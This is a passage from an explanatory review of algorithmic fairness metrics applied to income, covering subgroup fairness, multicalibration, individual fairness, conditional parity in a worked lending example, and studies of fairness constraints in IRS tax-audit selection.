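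They reply that the two comparisons serve different purposes. Methods for sensitive attributes usually try to remove a gap from a model's predictions, whereas a gap between areas should lead someone to ask what is wrong with the area. If a model correctly predicts that pupils from a badly funded school will struggle at university, changing the predictions doesn't improve the school. This is a good reason to interpret the result differently, but it doesn't show that auditors need different statistics.

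Tang and colleagues also answer the objection that causal fairness research already covers social determinants. In this research, diagrams use arrows to link causes to effects, and researchers measure how much a person's race influences the outcome. An arrow from race to education can stand for segregated neighbourhoods and bad schools. Tang and colleagues reply that such a diagram lets a researcher ask what would happen if the applicant's race were different, but not what would happen if the school had more money. Some conditions, such as pollution that harms everyone near a factory, also have nothing to do with the race or sex of the person affected. Most causal methods also assume that a change to one person leaves everyone else unaffected, but raising one resident's income changes the neighbourhood's average, which may affect the neighbours.

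A lender could also misuse area deprivation as an apparently neutral input to avoid Black neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues call this practice "proxy laundering", and would therefore normally restrict social determinants to audits, not decisions about individuals. They also ask auditors to measure how strongly each determinant correlates with sensitive attributes, and to check whether the results change when the boundaries change.

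### Subgroup fairness

The proposal to protect many groups at once addresses a weakness in tests that check one attribute at a time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A model approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It approves 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, so it satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, but it rejects every Black woman. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Less extreme cases seem common. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), standard fairness algorithms often meet their targets on single attributes while violating them for combinations.

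To prevent this, Kearns and colleagues define a large family *G* of groups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. *Subgroup fairness* requires that

P(*g*) × |P(*D* = 1 | *g*) − P(*D* = 1)| ≤ γ, for every group *g* in *G*

P(*g*) is the group's share of the population, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. In the example, Black women are 25% of the population and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the average, so the left side is 0.125. A similar condition applies to false positive rates.

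The formula gives little protection to small groups. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up 2.5% of applicants, like the carers in the lending study described earlier, could have an approval rate 40 percentage points below average and still pass the test. Some allowance is necessary because an auditor can't reliably estimate the approval rate of a tiny group, but a group that makes up a small share of applicants can still contain thousands of people.

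An auditor who checked every combination of 18 yes-or-no attributes would have more than 260,000 groups to examine. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem, in which the auditor looks for a rule that predicts the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a rule predicts them well, the people it picks out are being treated differently from the rest. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find such a rule, though ordinary machine learning methods often do well in practice. To train a fair model, they set up a game in which an Auditor repeatedly finds the worst-treated group and a Learner adjusts the model in response.

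This method still requires a list of attributes. The researcher first divides a person's features into protected and unprotected ones, and only the protected ones can define groups. The auditor may not know that the others exist. If the researcher treats income as unprotected, none of the 260,000 groups will be defined by income.

Kearns and colleagues had to choose which attributes to protect in their own experiment, where they predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They picked 18, mostly about race. These included the average incomes of different racial groups in each community, so income was included as part of the description of race. They note that other features, such as those on gender, "arguably could or should be protected as well".

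### Multicalibration

Subgroup fairness with approval rates raises the same problem for income as demographic parity does. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a condition that asks for accurate predictions instead. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. *Multicalibration* requires this in every group of a large family *C*:

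|P(*Y* = 1 | *f* = *v*, *S*) − *v*| ≤ α, for every group *S* in *C* and every prediction *v*

Here *f* is the predicted chance of repayment and α is the permitted error. The full definition also allows the condition to fail for a small share of each group.

Suppose a bank's model gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood a 60% chance of repaying, when half of them actually have a 90% chance and the other half 30%. The average is 60%, so the model is calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole. But if the bank lends only to people whose predicted chance is above 80%, it refuses all the reliable borrowers there. If a record of paying rent on time separates the two halves, and the family *C* includes the group with such a record, multicalibration requires the model to give the two halves different predictions.

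The training method starts with the same prediction for everyone, then repeatedly searches for a group whose predictions are wrong on average and corrects them, until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration reduces overall accuracy by almost nothing, which is unusual for a fairness requirement. Multicalibration also allows approval rates to differ between groups. If low earners default more often, the model can predict that, as long as it is also right about the low earners who repay. Someone who considers income a legitimate reason for a bank's decisions could therefore accept multicalibration across income groups while rejecting demographic parity.

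Error rates may also differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are well calibrated. Yet on the sunny days, the predicted chance of rain was much higher in the first city. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Similarly, nobody could have known in advance which people in a poor group would be reliable borrowers among those rejected on the basis of an accurate credit score.

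The groups in *C* need no connection to race or any other sensitive attribute. They can be any groups that a simple enough computation can pick out from the recorded data, such as all combinations of four features. This comes closest to doing without a list, because the only choices left are which features to record and how complicated a group may be. Adding groups requires little extra data, since the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. An auditor who tests 100 attributes separately risks several false alarms, but the sample size in this method accounts for the number of groups.

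Higher accuracy requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum sample size that applies even when there are few groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends such results to models that predict several linked quantities. In its examples, halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as much data with two quantities and about 32 times as much with three. Both papers assume that someone has already chosen the groups.

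Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition's guarantee means little if the recorded features are "too limited to identify the qualified members" of a group. The condition also doesn't correct existing inequalities. They point out that a group's salaries may be low because of past discrimination, and a model can predict the resulting defaults perfectly without compensating for that discrimination.

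### Individual fairness

It is also possible to define fairness without any groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a decision system to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to specify a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision, up to 1 for those who are completely different. For a yes-or-no decision, *individual fairness* then requires that

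|P(approve *x*) − P(approve *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), for every pair of people *x* and *y*

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Within these limits, the bank can choose the most profitable rule.

The formula is the same whichever distance is used, so the disagreement about income reappears in the choice of distance. Two applicants might each spend 10% of their income on repayments, with one earning $2,500 a month and the other $8,000. If the distance depends on the share of income spent on the loan, they are nearly identical and the bank must treat them alike. If it depends on income itself, the bank may approve one and refuse the other.

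Dwork and colleagues call the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision. They say it will probably be "society's current best approximation" to the truth in practice, and mention credit scores as an existing example. People couldn't compare every pair of applicants, so *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests having a panel of experts judge a small sample of pairs. This can support a weaker guarantee than fairness between all individuals.

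A reasonable-looking distance can still allow large gaps between groups. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a company shows better loan offers to people with high credit scores, and the distance is based on those scores. In a population of 1,000 with their proportions, 90 of the 100 minority members have low scores, compared with 90 of the other 900 people. The system is individually fair, but it shows the better offer to 10% of the minority and 90% of everyone else.

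They suggest that society could adjust the distance if the scores reflect unequal opportunities. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group would then count as similar to the strongest members of an advantaged group, even if their scores are lower. This is close to Roemer's idea of ranking people within their own type, and it also requires someone to decide first whether family income is a circumstance to adjust for.

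### When nobody has recorded income

Subgroup fairness and multicalibration can only protect groups that someone can identify from the data. If a hospital doesn't ask patients what they earn, its auditor can't define a low-income group, however many combinations of age, sex and diagnosis the software searches. Individual fairness has a similar problem, since an auditor who doesn't know patients' incomes can't compute a distance between patients that depends on income.

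The auditor might guess income from a proxy such as the patient's address. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, note that no method can guarantee multicalibration without the true group data, but they show how to calculate a worst case:

true error ≤ error on the guessed group + the smaller of *e* and √(*m* × *e*)

Here *e* is the share of people the proxy puts in the wrong group, and *m* is the model's average squared error. Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting a model's predictions for the guessed groups lowers this worst case, and they report good results on census data and chest X-rays.

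The guarantee weakens as the proxy misclassifies more patients. Suppose the proxy misclassifies 20% of patients, *m* is 0.1 and the error on the guessed group is 0.02. The true error could then be as high as 0.16. The measure counts people outside the group as zero, so if 30% of patients have low incomes, the predictions for them could be off by more than 50 percentage points on average. If the proxy misclassifies only 2%, the worst case falls to about 13 points. To find out how often its proxy is wrong, the hospital needs a comparable dataset that records people's incomes.

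## Income as an input, an explanation or a protected attribute: a worked lending example

Researchers disagree about income on four questions: whether a difference in income justifies a difference in approvals, whether forcing a model to treat income groups alike helps anyone, whether systems in use treat people differently based on income, and what fairness research is for. Experiments can test whether constraints help and whether unequal treatment occurs, but they can't settle whether income justifies a gap in approvals. Two researchers can agree on every number in a lender's records and still disagree about whether the lender was fair. The example below uses an invented lender, small enough to check by hand, to show how.

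### One lender, three answers

The lender receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B, which could be two ethnic groups, or men and women. In group A, 300 applicants have high incomes, compared with 100 in group B. The lender looks only at the income band, and approves 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants in each group.

| | High income | Low income | All applicants | Approval rate |
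|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 of 300 | 60 of 200 | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Group B | 80 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| Both groups | 320 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |

An auditor finds a gap of 20 percentage points when she compares A with B, no gap when she compares A with B within the same income band, and a gap of 50 points when she compares the two income bands. The lender uses income as an input in all three cases, but the auditor ignores it in the first comparison, uses it as an explanation in the second and treats it as the sensitive attribute in the third.

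The gaps also need different remedies. Suppose the lender still wants to make 500 loans. It could equalise approval rates between the groups but keep its 50-point preference for high incomes within each group, or it could approve half of the applicants in each income band. To compare the costs, assume that 90% of high-income borrowers and 70% of low-income borrowers repay, and that the lender can't tell who will repay within a band, so it effectively chooses at random there.

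| | Original rule | Equal rates for A and B | Equal rates for both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, group A | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| High income, group B | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Low income, group A | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Low income, group B | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Gap between groups | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between bands | 50 points | 42 points | 0 |
| Expected defaults | 86 | 90 | 110 |

Equalising the groups raises expected defaults by only four, but the lender has to treat people with the same income differently according to their group. If the groups were ethnic, US and EU law would generally forbid that. Approving half of each band removes both gaps without treating anyone differently by group, but it moves 120 loans from high-income to low-income applicants. Each of those loans is 20 percentage points more likely to fail, so expected defaults rise by 24.

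Someone who cares mainly about access to credit could instead point out that 210 low-income borrowers get loans and repay them under the new rule, up from 126. But 36 more low-income borrowers default, and the lender turns away 108 more high-income applicants who would have repaid.

The cost depends heavily on the assumption that the lender chooses applicants at random. Of the 600 low-income applicants, 420 would repay. A lender who could identify them, perhaps from rent records, could make 300 loans in that band with no defaults.

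### Conditional demographic parity

The lender's original rule satisfies conditional demographic parity with income as the explanation. The condition is that

P(approved | group A, income *r*) = P(approved | group B, income *r*), for every income band *r*

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) uses a loan example to show why overall approval rates can mislead. A lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women, but at every income level it approves men 20 percentage points more often. The overall rates match only because the women applying have higher incomes. The lender therefore satisfies demographic parity but violates conditional demographic parity, which compares men and women with the same income. In this case, treating income as a legitimate reason for lending decisions makes the fairness test stricter.

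The test also depends on which explanatory variables are permitted. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that with none permitted, the test becomes ordinary demographic parity. If every variable except the sensitive attribute is permitted, it amounts to "fairness through unawareness", which requires only that the model not use the attribute itself. As an auditor permits more variables, the test therefore goes from one that many reasonable lenders would fail to one that almost any lender could pass.

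### How much of a gap income explains

Most real gaps are neither fully explained nor fully unexplained. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, give a way to divide them. They split the total gap into an explainable part and "bad discrimination", and ask developers to remove only the bad part. This is *conditional non-discrimination*. To find the explainable part, they first estimate the approval rate that each band would have had without bias, which they take to be the average of the two groups' rates in that band. Then

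explained gap = sum over bands of (share of A in the band − share of B in the band) × unbiased approval rate

For the original lender, this is (60% − 20%) × 80% + (40% − 80%) × 30%, or 32 − 12 = 20 points, so income explains the whole gap.

Now suppose the lender favours group A, approving 85% of its high-income applicants and 35% of its low-income ones, compared with 75% and 25% in group B. The overall approval rates become 65% for group A and 35% for group B, a gap of 30 points. The average of the two groups' rates is still 80% for high-income applicants and 30% for low-income ones, so income explains 20 points of the gap and the remaining 10 are bad discrimination.

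The formula averages the two groups' rates in each income band instead of pooling all the applicants in the band. Because most high-income applicants belong to the favoured group, pooling would make high incomes look more valuable to the lender than they are. The explained part would rise to nearly 22 points and the bad part would shrink to about 8, so some of the bias against group B would be counted as an ordinary preference for high incomes.

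Žliobaitė and colleagues also show that ignoring explanations can lead to what they call reverse discrimination. In their tests on census data, methods that forced equal overall rates for women and men turned out to have overcorrected when the researchers allowed for some explanations, such as age or working hours. The rule that equalises A and B in the lending example has the same effect, because it gives group B applicants a 20-point advantage over group A applicants in the same income band.

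In the best-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reanalyse figures from six departments. Women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. When they adjust for the department each person applied to, these shares become 42% and 40%. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

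"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes this kind of comparison, called *conditional demographic disparity*, as standard evidence in European discrimination cases. Group B makes up 40% of the lender's approved applicants and 60% of its refused ones. Within the high-income band, it makes up a quarter of both, and within the low-income band, two-thirds of both. The measure gives the size of a disparity, and judges decide whether it is too large.

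### Who decides what counts as an explanation

The same arithmetic can remove a gap even when the explanation is a bad one. Suppose the lender sends most group B applicants to a branch that approves hardly anyone. An auditor who compares applicants within each branch may find no gap, because the branch "explains" the difference in approval rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity lets decision makers game the test. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) adds that conditioning on a proxy for the protected group can hide a disparity.

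In the Adult dataset, Žliobaitė and colleagues found that the income gap between women and men shrank sharply when they used family relationship as the explanation. But the values of that variable include "wife" and "husband", so it largely records sex. They leave it to lawyers to decide whether the variable is a legitimate explanation, and more generally assume that the law or an expert has chosen the explanation before the calculation starts. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) likewise assigns the choice to legal or domain experts, and *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that one can't justify the list of variables from the equation itself.

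Income is a more plausible explanation than family relationship, at least in lending. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) analyses a credit-scoring case in which a tribunal said the model should have considered factors such as income, expenditure, debt and assets. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) quotes the official commentary on US credit rules, which discusses a minimum income requirement for overdrafts that excludes more women and minority applicants. According to the commentary, the requirement is probably lawful if the lender can show that income is related to creditworthiness "for the level of credit involved". That wording supports income as an explanation only where the threshold fits the size of the loan. A lender that required an income of $80,000 a year for a $500 overdraft would struggle to justify the threshold.

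These sources support using income to assess creditworthiness, but they don't show that it justifies every difference in how a lender treats applicants. For example, a low income doesn't justify slower replies to an applicant's emails.

An auditor who holds several attributes fixed at once may soon have too few people to compare. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) suggests parity conditional on income for mortgages, but notes that groups shrink with each added condition. With five income bands, three age bands, four household types and two groups, 1,000 applicants would average about eight per combination.

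### Income as a resolving variable

Conditional parity compares rates without accounting for why group B has lower incomes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) includes such causes in its definition of discrimination. In its causal diagrams, group membership might influence income, which influences the loan decision. A *resolving variable* is one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some path leads from group membership to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

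Suppose members of group B earn less because employers pay them less for the same work. If we call income a resolving variable, the lender's original rule shows no unresolved discrimination, because group membership affects the decision only through income. If we do not, the path from group to income to decision is unresolved, and the lender is passing on the employers' discrimination. The approval table is the same either way. It would also be the same if group B earned less because more of its members chose to work part-time, although many people would then more readily accept income as a justification.

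Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points for such judgements. A sceptic objects to every path from group to decision unless a resolving variable justifies it, and so needs a reason to accept income. Someone with the "benevolent" view accepts every path except those that pass through a variable we have labelled a proxy, and so needs a reason to reject income. Caton and Haas list income as a proxy for gender, but that would be a reason to reject it only if the correlation were also objectionable in the decision at hand.

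The diagram can reveal problems that don't show up in approval rates. Suppose the lender marks down applicants with surnames common in group B, but gives a bonus of the same average size to members of a savings club that mostly serves group B. The effects cancel, so approval rates match within each income band and the lender passes the conditional test, although the paths through surnames and club membership are both unresolved. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even once the resolving variables are chosen, no criterion that uses only the observed data can detect unresolved discrimination in every case. An auditor also needs to know how the data came about, which is hard to establish for something with as many causes as income.

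### Metrics that preserve existing inequality

Lawyers have a related worry about metrics that take recorded outcomes as the standard of fairness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a metric *bias preserving* if a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes without error always satisfies it, and *bias transforming* otherwise. They class 13 of 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equal opportunity and equalised odds. Demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and the absence of unresolved discrimination are bias transforming.

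In the lending example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who would repay. These are 90% of the high-income band and 70% of the low-income band, or 82% of group A and 74% of group B. Because the lender makes no errors, it satisfies equalised odds between the groups and between the bands. If unfair pay has left group B with lower incomes and therefore more defaults, equalised odds still permits the resulting 8-point gap in approval rates.

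Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law aims both to stop new discrimination and to reduce such inherited disadvantage. In their view, a company that bases decisions on a bias-preserving metric in a field with a history of inequality may create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which it then has to rebut. They accept both kinds of metric for diagnosis. The EU directives don't protect income, so Wachter and colleagues' legal argument covers an income gap only when the gap also disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority.

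The criticism is strongest when the recorded outcomes are human decisions. If a hiring model is trained on the decisions of managers who rejected good applicants from poor families, equalised odds treats those rejections as correct. Repayment is different because a default happens whether or not the lender is prejudiced. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could push people in disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy.

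Their classification is also more favorable to conditional demographic parity than the example suggests it should be. They class it as bias transforming because a lender that predicts repayment perfectly can fail it. If 75% of low-income applicants in group A would repay but only 65% in group B, perhaps because families in group A have more savings, that lender's approval rates would differ by 10 points within the low-income band. But when the groups differ only in income, as in the original example, the test detects no problem, even if injustice caused group B's lower incomes.

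Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may choose explanations that suit them. They prefer conditional parity partly because it requires someone to choose the explanation, and they want companies to publish that choice with the results. Equalised odds is mathematically the same kind of test, with the recorded outcome as the explanation, though its users may never notice that they have accepted one. This is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't establish whether income is an acceptable explanation.

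Roy, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, argue that conditional parity overlooks economic privilege. They trained a model on the Adult dataset to satisfy conditional parity between women and men, with occupation as the explanation. They then compared the 5% of people with the largest capital gains with everyone else. The model gave a favourable prediction to 90% of the men and 86% of the women in the top group, but to only 24% of the men and 22% of the women in the rest. As in the invented example, predictions differed far more by economic position than by sex.

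The result is weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears. The favourable prediction here is a high income, which people with large capital gains tend to have. A model that predicts income accurately would therefore show a big gap between these groups.

### Where to divide incomes

Roy and colleagues had to decide who counted as privileged. They defend their choice of the top 5% partly on the grounds that the women's rate of favourable outcomes reached 80% of the men's only from about that point upwards. Another researcher could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

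Suppose a lender divides its applicants into five income bands of equal size and approves 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 75% of them, from the poorest to the richest. An auditor who wants two groups can draw the line in four places:

| Low-income group | Its approval rate | Everyone else's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 20% | 61% | 41 points |
| Poorest two-fifths | 30% | 68% | 38 points |
| Poorest three-fifths | 40% | 72.5% | 32.5 points |
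| Poorest four-fifths | 47.5% | 75% | 27.5 points |

The gap is 41 points if the auditor compares the poorest fifth with the rest, but 27.5 points if she compares the richest fifth with the rest. If a regulator tolerated gaps of up to 30 points, the lender could pass by choosing the second comparison, without changing any of its decisions.

Grazioso and colleagues avoid merging groups and report the largest gap between any two. In the lending example, that gap is 55 points, between the poorest and richest fifths. Their experiments merged outcomes rather than income groups, but the distortion is similar. They sorted people in the Adult dataset into three outcomes that combined income and education, then compared a model's predictions for women and men. The largest gap was 32 points. When they kept one outcome separate and merged the other two, the gap was 5, 27 or 32 points, depending on which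 outcome they kept separate. However, the largest gap becomes less reliable as income bands get narrower and contain fewer people.

The width of the income bands also matters when income is the explanation. Suppose the high-income band runs from $60,000 to $120,000, and the lender approves 70% of applicants at the bottom of it and 90% at the top. In group A, 240 of the 300 high-income applicants earn $120,000 and the rest earn $60,000. In group B, 80 of the 100 earn $60,000 and the rest earn $120,000. The lender therefore approves 86% of high-income applicants in group A and 74% in group B. The auditor sees a 12-point gap within the band even though the lender treats applicants with the same salary alike. Narrower bands would remove the gap, and Ghassemi and colleagues propose methods for explanations with many levels.

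*Fair Enough?* discusses the same choice for age, where an auditor can use equal-sized groups or divisions that people already recognise. Researchers have also proposed ways to let the data choose the lines:

- *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), a study of skin tone, forms groups whose members face similar levels of discrimination. With two groups, a simple version of this idea would divide the five bands above after the second, because 20% and 40% are fairly close, as are 60%, 70% and 75%.
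- *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) looks for bands that each contain the same mix of groups. This would defeat the purpose of an audit that uses income as an explanation. If A and B were spread across the bands in the same proportions, the formula of Žliobaitė and colleagues would give an explained gap of zero.

An income cutoff chosen from the lender's own results also needs checking on new applicants, since a search for patterns will sometimes find one by chance. For most audits, it is safer to set the cutoff before looking at the decisions, for example at an official poverty threshold, and to publish the approval rate for every income band so that readers can try other cutoffs.

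## What happened when fairness constraints were applied to income

In the lending example, which used invented numbers, approving the same share of both income bands raised expected defaults from 86 to 110. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested similar constraints on real records, using models that choose people for tax audits.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can audit only a small share of tax returns, and since the 1970s it has used statistical models to help choose them. For the taxpayer, the favourable decision is not to be audited. An audit takes time and causes worry even for people who owe nothing, and the IRS may hold back a refund until the audit ends, which is hard on families who need the money for rent.

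In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes near $1 million, even though people with high incomes misreport more. Black and colleagues measured misreporting using about 71,900 audits from 2010–14 that the IRS had assigned at random. These are much better evidence than ordinary audits, which target people the IRS already suspects. The share of people who owed at least $200 more than they reported rose fairly steadily with income, and the average shortfall was largest in the top tenth. Random audits still miss some evasion by the rich, so the true difference is probably larger.

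### Vertical equity

Most fairness metrics concern *horizontal equity*, which means treating like people alike. *Vertical equity* means treating people in different positions in appropriately different ways. An example is a progressive income tax, which takes a larger share of higher incomes.

What counts as "appropriately" is a value judgement. Audit rates could follow the rate of misreporting, or match the choices of an "oracle" who knew exactly what everyone owed. Policymakers might also want to spare poor people because an audit hurts them more. All of these suggest that audit rates should rise with income, or at least not fall, a property Black and colleagues call *monotonicity*.

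Demographic parity would require the same audit rate at every income. This would have been better for the poorest taxpayers than the 2014 audit rates, but it may be the wrong aim. Suppose 40% of a low-income group and 60% of a high-income group misreport, and the IRS audits 0.6% of each group. If everyone audited has misreported, a low-income misreporter has a 1.5% chance of being audited, compared with 1% for a high-income misreporter.

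Equalised odds fits vertical equity better, at least in theory. If *m* is the share of a group that misreports, *β* a misreporter's chance of an audit and *α* an honest taxpayer's chance, then

audit rate = *β* × *m* + *α* × (1 − *m*)

Equalised odds makes *β* and *α* the same in every group, so the audit rates of two groups differ by (*β* − *α*) × (*m*₂ − *m*₁). As long as misreporters are more likely to be audited than honest people, the group that misreports more is audited at a higher rate. With *β* at 1% and *α* at 0.1%, the audit rates in the example would be 0.46% for the low-income group and 0.64% for the high-income group.

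### What the constraints did

Black and colleagues divided taxpayers into tenths by reported income. They trained each model on three-quarters of the random audits, tested it on the rest and scaled the results up to the whole country. Each model scored every taxpayer, and the simulated IRS audited the 0.644% with the highest scores, or about 1.1 million people. That percentage was the average audit rate in those years.

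The main model was a random forest classifier, which combined many decision trees to predict how likely someone was to have underreported by at least $200.

| Model | Constraint | Revenue per year | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | None | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest classifier | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest classifier | Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
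| Random forest classifier | Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Random forest classifier | Equalised odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Random forest classifier | Monotonicity | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| Random forest predicting the amount owed | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |
| Oracle | None | $29.40 billion | 0% |

Under the equal opportunity metric, which requires equal true positive rates, taxpayers who misreport must have the same chance of an audit in every income group.

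Without constraints, the random forest was more accurate than the linear classifier but distributed audits worse. It seldom wasted an audit, but it found only about $2,700 per audit and rarely audited the top fifth of earners. The linear classifier, which resembles the method the IRS used historically, raised twice as much and audited high earners more often.

Demographic parity reduced the random forest's revenue by about 10%, equal true positive rates by 77% and equalised odds by 83%. None of the three models achieved the fairness that its constraint describes, so these figures don't measure how much revenue would be lost by achieving it. The constraints applied to the model's yes-or-no predictions for all taxpayers, whereas the IRS would act only on the highest scores.

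The demographic parity model flagged nearly the same share of every income group, between 35% and 37%. But the top 0.644% of its scores included almost nobody from the four highest income tenths, which begin at about $47,000. Similarly, the model with equal true positive rates flagged between 98% and nearly 100% of misreporters in every tenth on its training data, but under the audit budget it would audit between 0.9% and 3.4% of them, depending on the tenth.

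Black and colleagues also tried changing the cutoffs for each income group after training. This rarely affected the predictions the model was most confident about, so for two of the three constraints the overall pattern of audits stayed the same.

Monotonicity worked much better because they imposed it on the audits themselves. They looked for the best set of audits in which no income group had a lower audit rate than the group below it. Revenue fell by only $50 million, or less than 2%. Every income decile from the fourth up had the same audit rate, which is demographic parity for 70% of taxpayers. That suggests full demographic parity might also have cost little revenue if they had imposed it on the audits directly, although they do not report that result.

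### Predicting the amount owed

The largest change came from a model with no fairness constraint. When Black and colleagues trained the random forest to predict how much someone had underreported, rather than whether they had underreported, revenue rose to $10.22 billion. Audit rates also rose almost steadily with income, close to the oracle's pattern.

A hypothetical example shows why. One taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $2,000, perhaps because he claimed a tax credit he should not have. Another has complicated business income and a 40% chance of owing an extra $40,000. A classifier ranks the first taxpayer higher because he is more likely to owe, while a model that predicts amounts ranks the second higher because her expected shortfall is $16,000, compared with his $1,800. Black and colleagues think something similar happened in their data, where misreporting by high earners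 was harder to predict.

A fairness constraint doesn't stop the classifier from favoring small but likely errors. The constraint can move audits between income groups, but within each group the classifier still selects the people most likely to have made any error above $200. This is why the monotonic model audited more high earners without raising more money.

The results also depend on how large a shortfall counts as misreporting. When Black and colleagues counted only shortfalls above $10,000, the classifier selected high earners almost exclusively and raised about $10.1 billion, but with a threshold of $5,000 it concentrated on low earners even more than before. Raising the threshold is therefore not a reliable substitute for predicting the size of the shortfall.

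The switch would also have meant more audits of honest taxpayers. About 262,000 audits a year would have found less than $200, compared with 39,000 under the classifier. Someone who cares most about not bothering people who have paid their taxes could reasonably prefer the classifier. The revenue figures also leave out any effect on deterrence, which might require auditing some people who owe small amounts.

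### When the budget is in dollars

These comparisons hold the number of audits fixed but let their total cost vary. The audits chosen by the model that predicts amounts would have cost the IRS about $500 million a year in examiners' time, and those chosen by the classifier about $80 million. Black and colleagues estimate that the IRS actually spent $125 million a year. Auditing someone in the top tenth of earners can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit, since the IRS audits many low earners by mail and often sends an examiner to high earners.

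Each model had a budget of $125 million, which went to audits in the order the model ranked them until the money ran out. The classifier raised $3.7 billion. The model that predicts amounts raised only $2.2 billion, because its top-ranked audits were expensive and the budget covered only a few. When people were ranked instead by predicted return per dollar of audit cost, the model that predicts amounts raised the most, $21.1 billion, but nearly all of its audits fell on low earners. This looks much like what the IRS did in 2014.

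An agency that maximises its return on a small budget may therefore audit the poor most, even with a good prediction target. But the difference in cost is partly a policy choice. When the IRS audits someone by post, it treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study that looked at audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Up to 75% of these audits went against the taxpayer because the letter never arrived or the reply was missing or inadequate. Some of those people may have been entitled to the money.

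### US tax audits since then

Several of the same researchers later found that the choice of target also affects racial gaps in audit rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not know anyone's race. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS's main programme for auditing them looks for overclaimed credits, not all unpaid tax. In simulations, Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants when audits targeted overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate when they targeted total unpaid tax. Targeting total unpaid tax would also have found more of it, though at a higher cost per audit.

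Then IRS Commissioner Werfel confirmed the initial findings, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. The agency keeps its selection models confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check which targets it uses now. Audits still seem unevenly distributed by income. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that people with middle incomes are the least likely to be audited.

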